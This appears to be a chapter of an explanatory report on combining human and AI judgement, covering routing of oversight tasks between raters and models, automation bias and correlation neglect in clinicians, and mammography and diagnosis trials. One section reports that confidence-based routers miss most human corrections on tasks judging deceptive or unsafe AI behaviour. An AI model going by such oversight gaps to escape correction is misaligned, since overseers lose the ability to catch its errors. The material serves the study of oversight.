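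The researchers then looked for ways to help the raters with the uncertain sentences. Of the nine kinds of assistance they compared, only one made individual raters significantly more accurate than no assistance. It showed them the model's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. On sentences the model got right, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with assistance and 61.5% without, which was not a significant difference. Also showing the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right but reduced accuracy when it was wrong, because raters relied on the model too much, as the next section explains.

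In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw the search evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. That is about 37 more sentences than the unassisted majority got right, and it raised the routed system's accuracy to 91.3%. The evidence helped the raters even though the model that collected it was less accurate than they were on these sentences.

However, practice may explain part of this increase. The follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted figure came from the first round. In a still later round, unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at first. Routing to these more experienced raters gave 90.3% accuracy without any assistance. Search evidence no longer made a significant difference to them, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them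 less accurate. A company that uses this method should therefore retest both the threshold and the assistance as its raters improve.

### Routing across eight sets of oversight tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a broader and less encouraging test. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, solving reasoning problems and judging whether an AI system's behaviour was deceptive or unsafe. The most common answer in committees of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

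| Human committee | Sonnet | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 49.8% |
| right | wrong | 12.7% |
| wrong | right | 15.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 22.0% |

Perfect routing of each item to either the human or Sonnet would have given the right answer on 78.0% of items, nearly 13 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. Much of this gain was possible because people and models made different mistakes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's errors. On seven of the eight datasets, human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall.

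To improve on Sonnet, a router has to send enough of the right cases to humans. If it sent them half of the items in the second row of the table and 30% of those in the third, it would gain 6.4 points and lose 4.7, for a net gain of 1.7. If it sent equal shares of both, it would do worse than Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each of which combined a dataset, a way of measuring the model's confidence, a way of calibrating it and a pairing of humans with a model. They tested up to three rules on each configuration. One picked whichever of the human and the model was more confident, another used the human's answer when the model's confidence was below a fitted threshold, and the third used regressions to predict which of the two was more likely to be right. Even the rule that did best on the test data in each configuration was on average 0.3 points worse than the better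 of the human and the model alone.

That standard is demanding, because the better source can differ between datasets and a company may not know in advance which it is. Some routers did slightly better than always using Sonnet. On the 3,163 test items, picking the more confident source between Sonnet and unassisted humans gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This gain was statistically significant but small compared with perfect selection, which would have reached 79.1%. None of the routers trained on the internal activations of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, consistently beat the better source.

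Giving the raters AI assistance made the problem worse. One method showed them three candidate answers from Sonnet with short justifications, and another had Gemini split the task into smaller questions, many of which it answered itself. The first changed the committees' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%, and the second raised it to 64.5%. But on the items where the model was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. Assisted raters were more accurate mainly where the model was right, so routing cases to them could improve accuracy less. With Sonnet's candidates, the accuracy of perfect selection would have fallen from 78% to about 72%.

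Corrections fell sharply, but we can't be sure that assistance caused all of the decline, because the researchers have no record of randomly assigning people to the conditions. The pattern is still a warning for oversight. On one set of unsafe plans, unassisted committees gave the right answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two assisted groups.

### Why the results differ

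The two studies differ partly because the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the fact-checking study. There, the low-confidence group contained 47% of the model's errors but only 10% of its right answers. If confidence scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. In Shi and colleagues' data, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, while agreement within the human committees had an AUROC of only 0.64. At 0.73, a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers would catch only about a third of the errors.

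Recalibration couldn't fix this, since it doesn't improve the ranking. How the studies measured confidence may also have mattered. Jain and colleagues trained their model for fact-checking and drew 50 samples per sentence, while Shi and colleagues drew five to measure agreement, which allows only a few distinct levels of confidence.

Still, an AUROC of 0.73 should have allowed a larger gain than the 0.9 points that routing achieved. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the best threshold would have gained about 3.4 points if Sonnet's confidence were otherwise unrelated to the humans' mistakes. The shortfall suggests that people were often wrong on the items where Sonnet had low confidence. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, the human majority's accuracy was only 11 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on the others, while the model's was 32 points lower.

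The choice of tasks probably contributed too. The fact-checking model kept most of the sentences and was right on 92% of those. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, so a router could safely leave fewer cases to the model.

Confidently wrong models are a more serious problem, because a router that relies on confidence leaves their errors in place. On items about unsafe plans, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. The router that picked the more confident source broke ties in favour of the model, so it rejected 39 correct answers from human committees. The problem was concentrated in the three datasets about deceptive or unsafe behaviour, the tasks that matter most for safety. On these, three routers all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that humans could have made, compared with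 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.

Some of the fitted routers hardly used the human answers. With Gemini, the regression rule based on agreement between samples chose the model every time and so missed all 418 available human corrections. The threshold rule chose the model on 98% of items. Such a router can look safe because it does about as well as the model alone, but the humans contribute almost nothing.

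Jain and colleagues fitted one threshold to one task, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each rule on a mixture of tasks and then used it on all of them. In one case, this reduced accuracy on a set of factual questions from Gemini's 89.2% to 78.3%, because the router relied too much on assisted humans who were less accurate than the model. On the two datasets that Shi and colleagues left out of the fitting, rules that used unassisted humans did not reduce accuracy, but they raised it by at most 1.5 points.

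Rules written in words didn't carry over well either. Shi and colleagues gave a language model a list of the kinds of questions on which people had beaten AI in an earlier study, and asked it to route new questions accordingly. Following its choices was on average about one point less accurate than using the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, it was about seven points less accurate.

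An organisation should test its router on labelled cases from each task the router will be used for. Those cases should include some on which the model was confident, and people should judge them without seeing the model's answer. Otherwise the organisation won't know how often the router leaves a case to the model when the model is confident but wrong.

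## When the human does the combining

With assistance, the clinician sees the model's 30% and combines it with her own judgment, without set weights. She usually can't say how much the model influenced her final figure, and she may weigh it differently for the next patient. A clinic that pools the clinician's and model's figures by formula can look up how much influence each has and correct it against past outcomes.

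### Four ways to misweigh the model

Suppose the clinician arrives at her 2% before she sees the model's output. We can then describe her final judgement with the formula

final log odds = d × (her own log odds) + b × (what the model's evidence adds).

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study radiologists. The right weights are b = 1 and d = 1, as long as the last term counts only evidence the radiologist doesn't already have.

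Suppose also that both sources have looked at the same scan, as in an earlier example, and that the scan alone would give a probability of 10%. The model's other records then add 1.35 to the log odds, so the right total is −3.89 + 1.35 = −2.54, or a probability of 7%. The table shows how four common errors change this figure.

| Error | What the clinician does | Final probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
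| None | Gives both terms a weight of 1 | 7% | send home |
| Automation bias | Gives the model's new evidence a weight of 2 | 23% | biopsy |
| Underweighting the model | Gives the model's new evidence a weight of ½ | 4% | send home |
| Anchoring on the model | Starts from 30% and gives her own separate evidence a weight of ½ | 16% | biopsy |
| Correlation neglect | Counts the scan twice | 14% | biopsy |

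Anchoring means staying too close to the first number a person considers. In the table, the clinician considers the model's number first. If she had made her own estimate first and then moved only half as far as she should, she would have ended at 4%, as if she had underweighted the model. Anchoring therefore makes the weights depend on which number she considers first.

Correlation neglect means treating the model's evidence as independent of one's own. The clinician compares the model's 30% with the base rate of 5%, so she adds 2.10 to her log odds instead of 1.35, even though her 2% already reflects the scan. Here, this is equivalent to giving the model's new evidence a weight of about 1.55, but the effective weight changes with the overlap. If the scan alone gave 30%, the model's other records would have added nothing, but she would still move from 2% to 14%. If it gave 50%, those records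 would have lowered the probability, so she should go below 2%, but she would again move up to 14%.

Counting the same evidence twice is especially tempting when the doctor and the AI agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people, where the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the second flag only repeats what the doctor saw in the same image, the probability stays near 6.5%.

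Different errors can lead to nearly the same final figure, as with the 14% and 16% in the table. To tell which error its clinicians make, a clinic needs to record their unaided estimates as well as their final judgements.

### False alarms and missed cases

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two results of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her to.

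A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, shows how commission depends on experience. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

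*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes evidence of omission errors from an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

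Some drop is reasonable, because the absence of a flag is evidence that the patient is healthy. But a reader who sees no flag may also search the image less carefully. She then collects less evidence of her own, and better weights can't make up for that.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

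| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right barely half as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was correct. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

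These figures don't measure how much harm a real system would do. The AI was simulated, and Sánchez points out that its 30% error rate in the main set was far above that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists in both columns had also seen a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice. The loss from bad advice compared with no advice is probably smaller.

The effect may not be specific to machines either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

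### What radiologists do with a probability

To measure the weights themselves, Agarwal and colleagues collected radiologists' probabilities for the same patients with and without AI assistance. Their experiment had 227 participants and used chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI saw only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

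The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its probabilities moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. It helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects offset each other. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

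Agarwal and colleagues then fitted several versions of the formula above. In the version that fitted best by a wide margin, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own log odds a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent. They therefore made two of the four errors, underweighting and correlation neglect.

With those weights, the clinician in the running case would move from 2% to about 5%, however much her evidence overlaps with the model's. (This extrapolates slightly, because the researchers limited all probabilities to between 5% and 95%.) As shown earlier, the right figure is 14% with no shared evidence, 7% if the scan alone gives 10%, and 2% if the model has added nothing to the scan. She would therefore move too little in the first two cases and too far in the third.

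Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. A radiologist who gives the AI's new evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so any change in her decision is for the better. Correlation neglect can move her in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised theirs, although a correct combination would have lowered them. Where the theory predicted a move in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's probability increased the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. Where the theory predicted a move in the right direction but not far enough, seeing it reduced the error by 0.095.

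The radiologists' unaided probabilities did contain information that the AI's lacked. A logistic regression on both had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists failed to achieve this gain when they did the combining themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

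This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed the AI too readily. The set-ups may explain part of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues showed a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas Agarwal's participants saw probabilities, read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output. Accuracy under wrong advice also isn't enough to show that people give a model too much weight, because even someone who gives it too little will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Measuring the weight requires cases where the advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones from the same models.

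### When help turns into harm

Correlation neglect does the most damage when a model is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows. Amin and colleagues worked out the threshold for a person estimating a numerical quantity, such as the size of a tumour. They measure each source's quality by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The person's precision is τ_H, the model's is τ_A, and the precision of the general knowledge available before either source is τ₀. The overlap λ is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has.

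On her own, the person has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). If she sees the model's estimate and treats it as independent, her error becomes

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is what her error would be if the two sources were independent. The second is the error the overlap adds. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the model's precision is 0.5 and the overlap is 80%. Her error is 0.500 without the model. It would fall to 0.493 if she used the model's estimate perfectly, but because she double counts, it rises to 0.528, so she would be better off not seeing the estimate.

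If the overlap is below one half, even a weak model helps her. If it is above one half, the model helps only when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Past a second threshold, the model alone does better than the person who sees its output. The table gives the model precisions at which each arrangement is best, again with τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person who sees the model is best | Model alone is best |
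|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 60% | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Complementarity is therefore possible only in a limited range, which shrinks as the overlap grows and in this example disappears at 75% overlap. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as models improve, provided they draw on the same kinds of data. If people also keep double counting, models in every field will eventually do better alone than with a person. However good the model was, though, a person who perfectly combined their own judgment with the model's would always add something.

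This is still theory, and nobody has measured the overlap in real work in these terms. The person in the model also makes only one mistake. Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI much less weight than the theory assumes, which probably limited the harm from double counting but also wasted much of the AI's information.

### Physicians and wrong language-model advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which might make wrong advice harder to resist. The most direct test is a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, in which 44 physicians worked through six cases and could consult a model's suggestions. Half were randomly assigned to receive unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, even though everyone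 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than unaided ones.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied physicians using a model that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer and citations from a system called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

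Before giving their final answers, the physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and their first answer had been right, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't randomize the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to judge that a citation supported it.

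Assistance seems to have helped the physicians, but they still did worse than CORA. The reported counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the assisted physicians.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which an algorithm could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of physicians who hadn't. The physicians evidently didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

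### The average over many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues shows the overall effect of such errors. Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the combination did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks had better results. The combination also tended to beat both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two, and to fall short when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong, and each unjustified override reduces accuracy.

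The meta-analysis is a limited guide to current practice. It contains few studies of large language models, though the same researchers' newer synthesis of generative AI found an even larger shortfall. Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether they had been right. Studies with this feedback had somewhat better results, but the evidence for a difference is tentative, and those studies may also have differed in other ways.

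### Remedies

**Judging first.** If the clinician records her own probability before seeing the model's, she can't adopt its figure without noticing that she has changed her mind. But this doesn't seem to be enough to correct how she weights the two probabilities. Some of Agarwal's radiologists read every case without the AI before reading it with the AI, and their results were similar to the others'. All of Chanda's physicians answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Judging first may also anchor people on their own estimates. Its surest benefit is that it provides the unaided probability that pooling requires.

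**Cognitive forcing** means designing the software so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it or ask for it. Amin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To trust or to think*, which found that such designs can reduce over-reliance. That helps if people give the model too much weight, but making them more sceptical could lower their accuracy if they already give it too little, as Agarwal's radiologists did.

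**Explanations.** The evidence is mixed on whether a model's explanations help people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't prevent the drop. In the reanalysis of the meta-analysis, explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also received feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. Explanations may help only people who have learned what the model's mistakes look like.

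The format of the AI's output seems to matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). The last column shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice when that choice was wrong, with a range where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

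| Output | GPT-4's first choice right | Radiologists' gain over no help | Matched a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but partly because the advice was better. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases in that format and on seven in the ranked format. In cases where the output was equally good in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The rates in the last column also come from different sets of cases, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. The high rates for ranked lists are still concerning, because doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind.

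A model can show the overseer its evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, described in the previous section, benefited from seeing search results and quotations in this way. This approach avoids giving people a number to copy or anchor on. It also shows them which evidence the model used, which could help them avoid counting the same evidence twice. But it gives up the model's judgement, so it suits cases where the person is the better judge of the evidence.

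In the trial with planted errors, 20 hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from those errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Teaching people a model's average accuracy probably isn't enough, because the right weight to give its probability depends on how much its evidence overlaps with their own. Practice on cases with known outcomes could teach them how to set that weight, at least in fields where outcomes arrive soon enough.

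The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported further remedies suggested by Dratsch, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal's experiment offers some evidence on these remedies. Its radiologists saw probabilities and learned about the AI, but still gave its predictions the wrong weight. Paying some of them for accuracy, one form of accountability, did not significantly change the AI's effect.

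Others would change the workflow instead of the person. In an editorial that the RSNA (2025) publicized, Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for clearly separate roles for AI systems and radiologists, which would turn assistance into a form of routing.

### When deferring is rational

Much of what looks like automation bias may be good judgement. If a model is far more accurate than the clinician, she should usually follow it when they disagree, which means she will share its mistakes. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the model 89% of the time. A study that looked only at the model's errors would show her following bad advice almost every time, even if she was using the best available rule.

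The radiologists in the mammography experiment also had some reason to trust the AI. Someone with no prior idea of a system's accuracy who sees it get ten out of ten answers right can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time. In the main set, the AI was right 70% of the time, so the experiment partly measured how people respond to a misleading track record.

Chanda's data allow a more direct check. The table covers the 219 answers where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

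| Did a citation seem to support CORA? | Physician was right | CORA was right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 | 121 | 101 |
| No | 25 | 50 | 40 |

The physicians abandoned 17 of their own right answers but failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA. Always following CORA would have given more right answers in both rows. By this measure they gave CORA too little weight, even when a citation seemed to support its answer. They were sensible to trust supported answers much more, since those were more likely to be right.

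Deferring to a very accurate model does little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In only 32 readings (0.6%), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the model's output, and they improved more often than they got worse.

But a clinician shouldn't defer every time, even to a much better model. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the model's answer is right. She should overrule it if she has separate evidence against it that outweighs those odds, such as a label showing that the scan belongs to another patient. If she has stopped looking for such evidence, she will agree with the model even when the evidence exists, so the clinic can't use her agreement to judge whether the model is right.

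## What trials of clinical decision support found

Clinical trials measure whether a model's advice improves decisions about patients. Many of them, including the largest randomized one, compare doctors with and without a model but never test the model alone, so they can't show complementarity.

### AI support compared with two radiologists

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this practice or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious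 areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

The workflow therefore never used a formula to combine the score with a radiologist's probability. In the running case, a clinic that copied this workflow would use the model's 30% to decide whether a second clinician examines the patient, and also show the 30% to the first clinician. The trial tested this mix of routing and assistance as a whole, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the triage and how much from what the radiologists saw on the screen.

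The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
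| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had set out to show that AI support doesn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result just meets that standard. The data don't establish ecancer's claim that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%.

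The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it partly reflects the larger number of cancers found in the AI group, 420 against 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If its total had also been 355, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of 76.9%, which accounts for about half of the reported gain. The other half comes from extra cancers with no counterpart in the control group during the two years. Some of these would probably have surfaced later, when they are harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

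The workflow still compares well with two radiologists. It found more cancers, and Sánchez reports that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Nobody can say whether it beat the AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by the AI.

A German study was larger but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist use AI support to read their mammograms with 201,079 women whose radiologists didn't use it. The AI tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", which prompted radiologists to take a second look only after they had called a mammogram normal that the AI rated highly suspicious.

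Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The detection rates are statistically adjusted because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they used it more often on mammograms that it had tagged as normal. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of 0.4 rather than 1.0, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

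In the study's AI group, the safety net led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) found a cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and only 20 of them (1%) had cancer. Recalls were therefore far more likely to find cancer when the AI had corrected a radiologist than when a radiologist had overruled the AI.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the study, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. This approach leaves the easy cases to the model. A later trial of 31,301 women used it in practice and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

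### Screening studies that also tested the model

The strongest prospective study with an AI-only comparison is ScreenTrustCAD, run at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system each independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three read the same mammograms, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of the three would have found.

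| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI and the two radiologists found almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Of the 269 cancers, the AI and the radiologists both flagged 227, the AI alone flagged 19, and the radiologists alone flagged 23. One radiologist paired with the AI found more cancers than either the AI alone or two radiologists.

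That doesn't yet prove complementarity, because when one flag is enough, a pair of readers always finds at least as many cancers as either reader alone. The pair also raises more false alarms. Here, "AI only" means that the AI replaced the first readers. Radiologists still discussed every mammogram it flagged, could see its markings when they did so, and decided on recalls.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used nearly the same design with 15,356 women in Germany and report the recalls as well. They found 115 cancers. (Cancers that no reader flagged don't count in either study, so the true totals are higher.)

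| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 88 | 494 | 18% |
| AI only | 102 | 424 | 24% |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 689 | 15% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 110 | 704 | 16% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 115 | 838 | 14% |

The AI found more cancers than the average radiologist, with fewer recalls. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 8 more cancers but led to 280 more recalls, 272 of them needless, or 34 needless recalls for each extra cancer. The pair does better than the AI as the sole first reader only if missing a cancer is more than 34 times as bad as a needless recall, which corresponds to an action threshold below about 3%.

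Letting the AI flag more mammograms could also find more cancers, without a radiologist as first reader. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a modified rule for the AI would have found at least 107 cancers while sending 1,759 mammograms to the discussion. A radiologist and the AI together found 110 and sent 1,848. The researchers chose the modified rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other women. But the comparison suggests that much of the radiologist's contribution as a first reader came from a lower threshold for flagging mammograms rather than from separate evidence.

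The radiologists contributed more afterwards, when they discussed the mammograms the AI had flagged. They dismissed 799 of the 1,223, so without the discussion nearly three times as many women would have been recalled.

A count of cancers also doesn't show how dangerous each one is. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found belonged to a group that usually grows slowly, while four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found 7, but it found 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, while the average radiologist found 10. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a radiologist who finds only a few cancers that the AI missed may still be finding the most dangerous ones.

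In other studies, too, the AI compared well with a single reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that cancer was more common among recalled women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, across five screening services, an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54. The AI's recall rate was 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the reader. The hospital in Stockholm later let the AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that the hospital then found more cancers and recalled fewer women, although the AI flagged more mammograms for discussion.

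AI assistance did less well in a study that compared radiologists alone, the AI alone, and radiologists assisted by the AI. *AI in Diagnostic Mammography Matches Radiologist Accuracy* describes how radiologists at a diagnostic mammography clinic reread the examinations that the AI had flagged. Their second reading distinguished patients with cancer from those without it better than their first, but no better than the AI alone.

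A trial needs to test the AI alone on its own patients, because accuracy figures from another country can't substitute for that test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUROC of 0.89 for AI alone. But the studies differed so much that the AUROC in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A radiologist may have little to add to an AI at the top of that range, but is probably a better source than one at the bottom.

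### Physicians with a language model

Language models have also been tested on diagnosis, a broader task than screening for breast cancer. In a 2024 randomized trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports average scores of 76% with access and 74% without, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians using the model did 16 points worse than the model by itself.

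Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. Later results are somewhat better for physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites a second randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved decisions about patient care when the information arrived in stages. It also cites newer evidence that the gains may depend on training physicians to use the model, or on a workflow designed for it.

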